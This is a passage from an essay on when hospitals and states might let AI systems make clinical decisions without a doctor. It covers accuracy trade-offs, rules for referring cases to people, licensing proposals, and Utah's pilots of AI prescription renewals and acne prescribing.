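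Emanuel agrees that AI needs real-world tests, and blames the shortage of them on missing rules for regulation, liability and payment. A hospital could start testing without these rules by having the system record a decision for every patient while doctors treat them as usual, then comparing the two. A later scan may show which diagnosis was right. But if the system preferred a different treatment, nobody would learn how the patient would have done on it, so a trial would eventually have to let the system decide.

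The main professional bodies reject AI care without a physician. The American College of Physicians says AI should be limited to a supportive role. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians "have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many patients probably wouldn't, but some might change their minds if they saw evidence that the model was safer, or if the nearest doctor was three hours away. Like the other side of this debate, the AMA has an interest in the outcome, because it represents people whose work is at stake.

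Whyte also argues that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, a claim that is harder to answer with test scores than his other argument. The AMA's new framework gives physicians the job of balancing risks in light of each patient's preferences and goals.

### What accuracy leaves open

A hospital can test whether a diagnostic program is better than its doctors, because a diagnosis such as "embolism" is either right or wrong. Whether PE-TER's recommendation of a "full dose" is right also depends on how bad the patient considers a clot compared with a bleed. A hospital could therefore have a good case for delegating the diagnosis but a poor one for delegating the treatment, unless the system first assessed how bad each outcome would be for this patient.

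Patients should also be able to refuse to have the software decide. One patient may reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of error to have a doctor who listens, while another may prefer the software because it is available at night. To let patients choose, a hospital has to tell them beforehand whether a doctor or the software will decide, and their agreement means less if it offers only the software.

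When a hospital delegates decisions to the system, it takes on more responsibility, and someone must still be able to tell a harmed patient what happened in their case. Putting a doctor's name on orders she never sees would not make that possible, and it would turn her into the moral crumple zone that Elish warned about.

Average accuracy can also hide failures in unusual patients. Suppose a program is right for 99 percent of patients who aren't pregnant but only 60 percent of those who are, and pregnant patients make up 1 percent of the total. Its overall accuracy is 98.6 percent, so the problem barely shows. The program can also repeat such a mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas doctors are less likely to all make the same mistake.

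None of this shows that a doctor should read every scan again. A doctor with 90 seconds per patient may not ask about anyone's values or notice an unusual case either. A fair comparison sets the system against the care patients actually get. Where there is no doctor, the alternative may be no care at all.

### Deciding some cases and passing on the rest

A hospital can also let the system decide some cases and send the others to a person. To choose well, it has to compare the two for each type of case. Let *S*(*x*) be the expected harm if the system decides case *x*, *P*(*x*) the expected harm if a person decides it, and *t* the cost of the person's time. The system should decide when

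*S*(*x*) ≤ *P*(*x*) + *t*

Suppose the 1,000 cases from the earlier example consist of 800 ordinary ones and 200 unusual ones:

| Cases | System right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary | 776 (97%) | 720 (90%) |
| 200 unusual | 124 (62%) | 160 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) |

If the system decides the ordinary cases and the clinician decides the unusual ones, they get 936 right, more than either would alone. The clinician also reads only a fifth of the files, so she can spend longer on each.

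Many designs use a simpler rule and refer any case in which the system's confidence is low to a person. This can fail because cases that are hard for the system may be even harder for the person. If the clinician were right in only 110 of the unusual cases, referring them would reduce the total number of correct decisions to 886, fewer than the system gets right alone. The hospital therefore has to test its clinicians on the kinds of cases they will receive, not just on average ones.

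The right threshold for letting a program decide alone depends on how bad a mistake would be and how often a person would catch it. Suppose a program can clear patients of embolism by itself, missing a clot is 50 times as bad as using a doctor's time for a review, and the doctor would catch every clot. The program should clear only patients whose chance of a clot is below 2 percent. If the doctor would catch only half of the clots, her review prevents half as much harm, so the threshold rises to 4 percent.

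This works only if the program's probabilities are accurate, and they are least reliable for patients unlike those in its data. For example, the program could wrongly clear a scan from a new machine and report high confidence. The hospital needs a separate check that refers unfamiliar cases to doctors regardless of the program's reported confidence, and it should have doctors review a random sample of the cases the program decided. Reviewing these cases would also help doctors stay in practice with ordinary patients.

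A cautious system may leave many cases for people to decide. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses an AI for online urgent care that made no recommendation in 21 percent of cases because its confidence was too low, even though the researchers had selected simple complaints and excluded incomplete records.

There is little direct evidence on how well such divisions work. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, those pairs slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but the experiments differed in other ways too, so the division may not have been the cause.

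### Licensing a system like a doctor

Somebody has to decide which systems may act alone and on which cases. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes licences for systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each one. Someone can support licensing without accepting Emanuel's forecast, since Wachter has argued that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

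Alon Bergman explained the plan to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, like a doctor in training, with clinicians reviewing its cases. A licence would cover only defined tasks in that setting. For example, the system might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would have to refer serious cases, and any outside its scope, to a person. The licence would expire after one or two years unless renewed.

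The exam is the weakest part of the plan. We can assume that a person who passes it also has ordinary abilities it does not test, such as noticing that a patient is too confused to answer, but we cannot assume this about software. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that systems with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may still do poorly at revising a judgment when conflicting information arrives. The supervised period is a better test because it uses the clinic's own patients. But a developer can replace a model overnight, so the licence would have to specify a version and require new tests after major changes.

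Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would instead have each state license clinical AI. It distinguishes informational from autonomous services and would bar states from using the rules to protect human clinicians' incomes. In August 2026, according to Axios, the FDA published a discussion paper about assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians.

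### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is already testing a narrow form of autonomous care. In January 2026, the state announced a trial with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity and answers questions about side effects and changes in their health. The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. At launch it covered 190 drugs and cost $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The law normally bars software from handling prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

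In the first phase, a physician has to approve each prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, although early reports described renewals without a doctor. The Hungarian news site Origo reported that this approval was still required in October 2026 (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). So the system has only given advice so far. Delegation would begin in the second phase, when the system could send renewals straight to a pharmacist.

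TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. It referred the other 28 percent to a physician, and physicians considered 31 percent of these referrals too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals that a physician would have held back for more information, such as a laboratory result, and about 87 unnecessary referrals.

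Some of those 65 renewals may have been safe. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, and that the disagreements mostly involved mild risks. But the 91 percent figure may overstate how well the system performs. The physicians relied on information that the system had collected, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they could easily have missed that symptom too. They also saw the system's recommendation before making up their minds. It would be a better test to have a doctor question a sample of patients from scratch.

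The licensing board learned of the agreement only after it was signed, and in April it asked the state to suspend the trial. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new drug interactions. The state refused but made the rules stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 and the state's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

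A rare danger may not show up even in 250 prescriptions. If none of them causes serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If thousands of people take the drug, that could mean dozens of injuries.

Each renewal carries the name of a physician employed by Doctronic, even in the second phase, when the physician may approve only the general protocol. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance or insure itself. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello still found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned that companies may expand such systems after approval with less scrutiny than they faced at first.

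Three months into the trial, Utah had received no reports of serious harm but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. The first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new state decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme.

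In October, Utah went further and allowed an app from Nolla Health to write new prescriptions for acne. The app examines photographs of the patient's face and can choose among eight creams and other skin treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician has to check every prescription before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 400, the app prescribes without prior approval, and a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10 percent once a month. If one prescription was badly wrong, a 10 percent check would have only a one in ten chance of finding it. That may be acceptable when the likely harm is red or peeling skin, but it would be reckless for a blood thinner.
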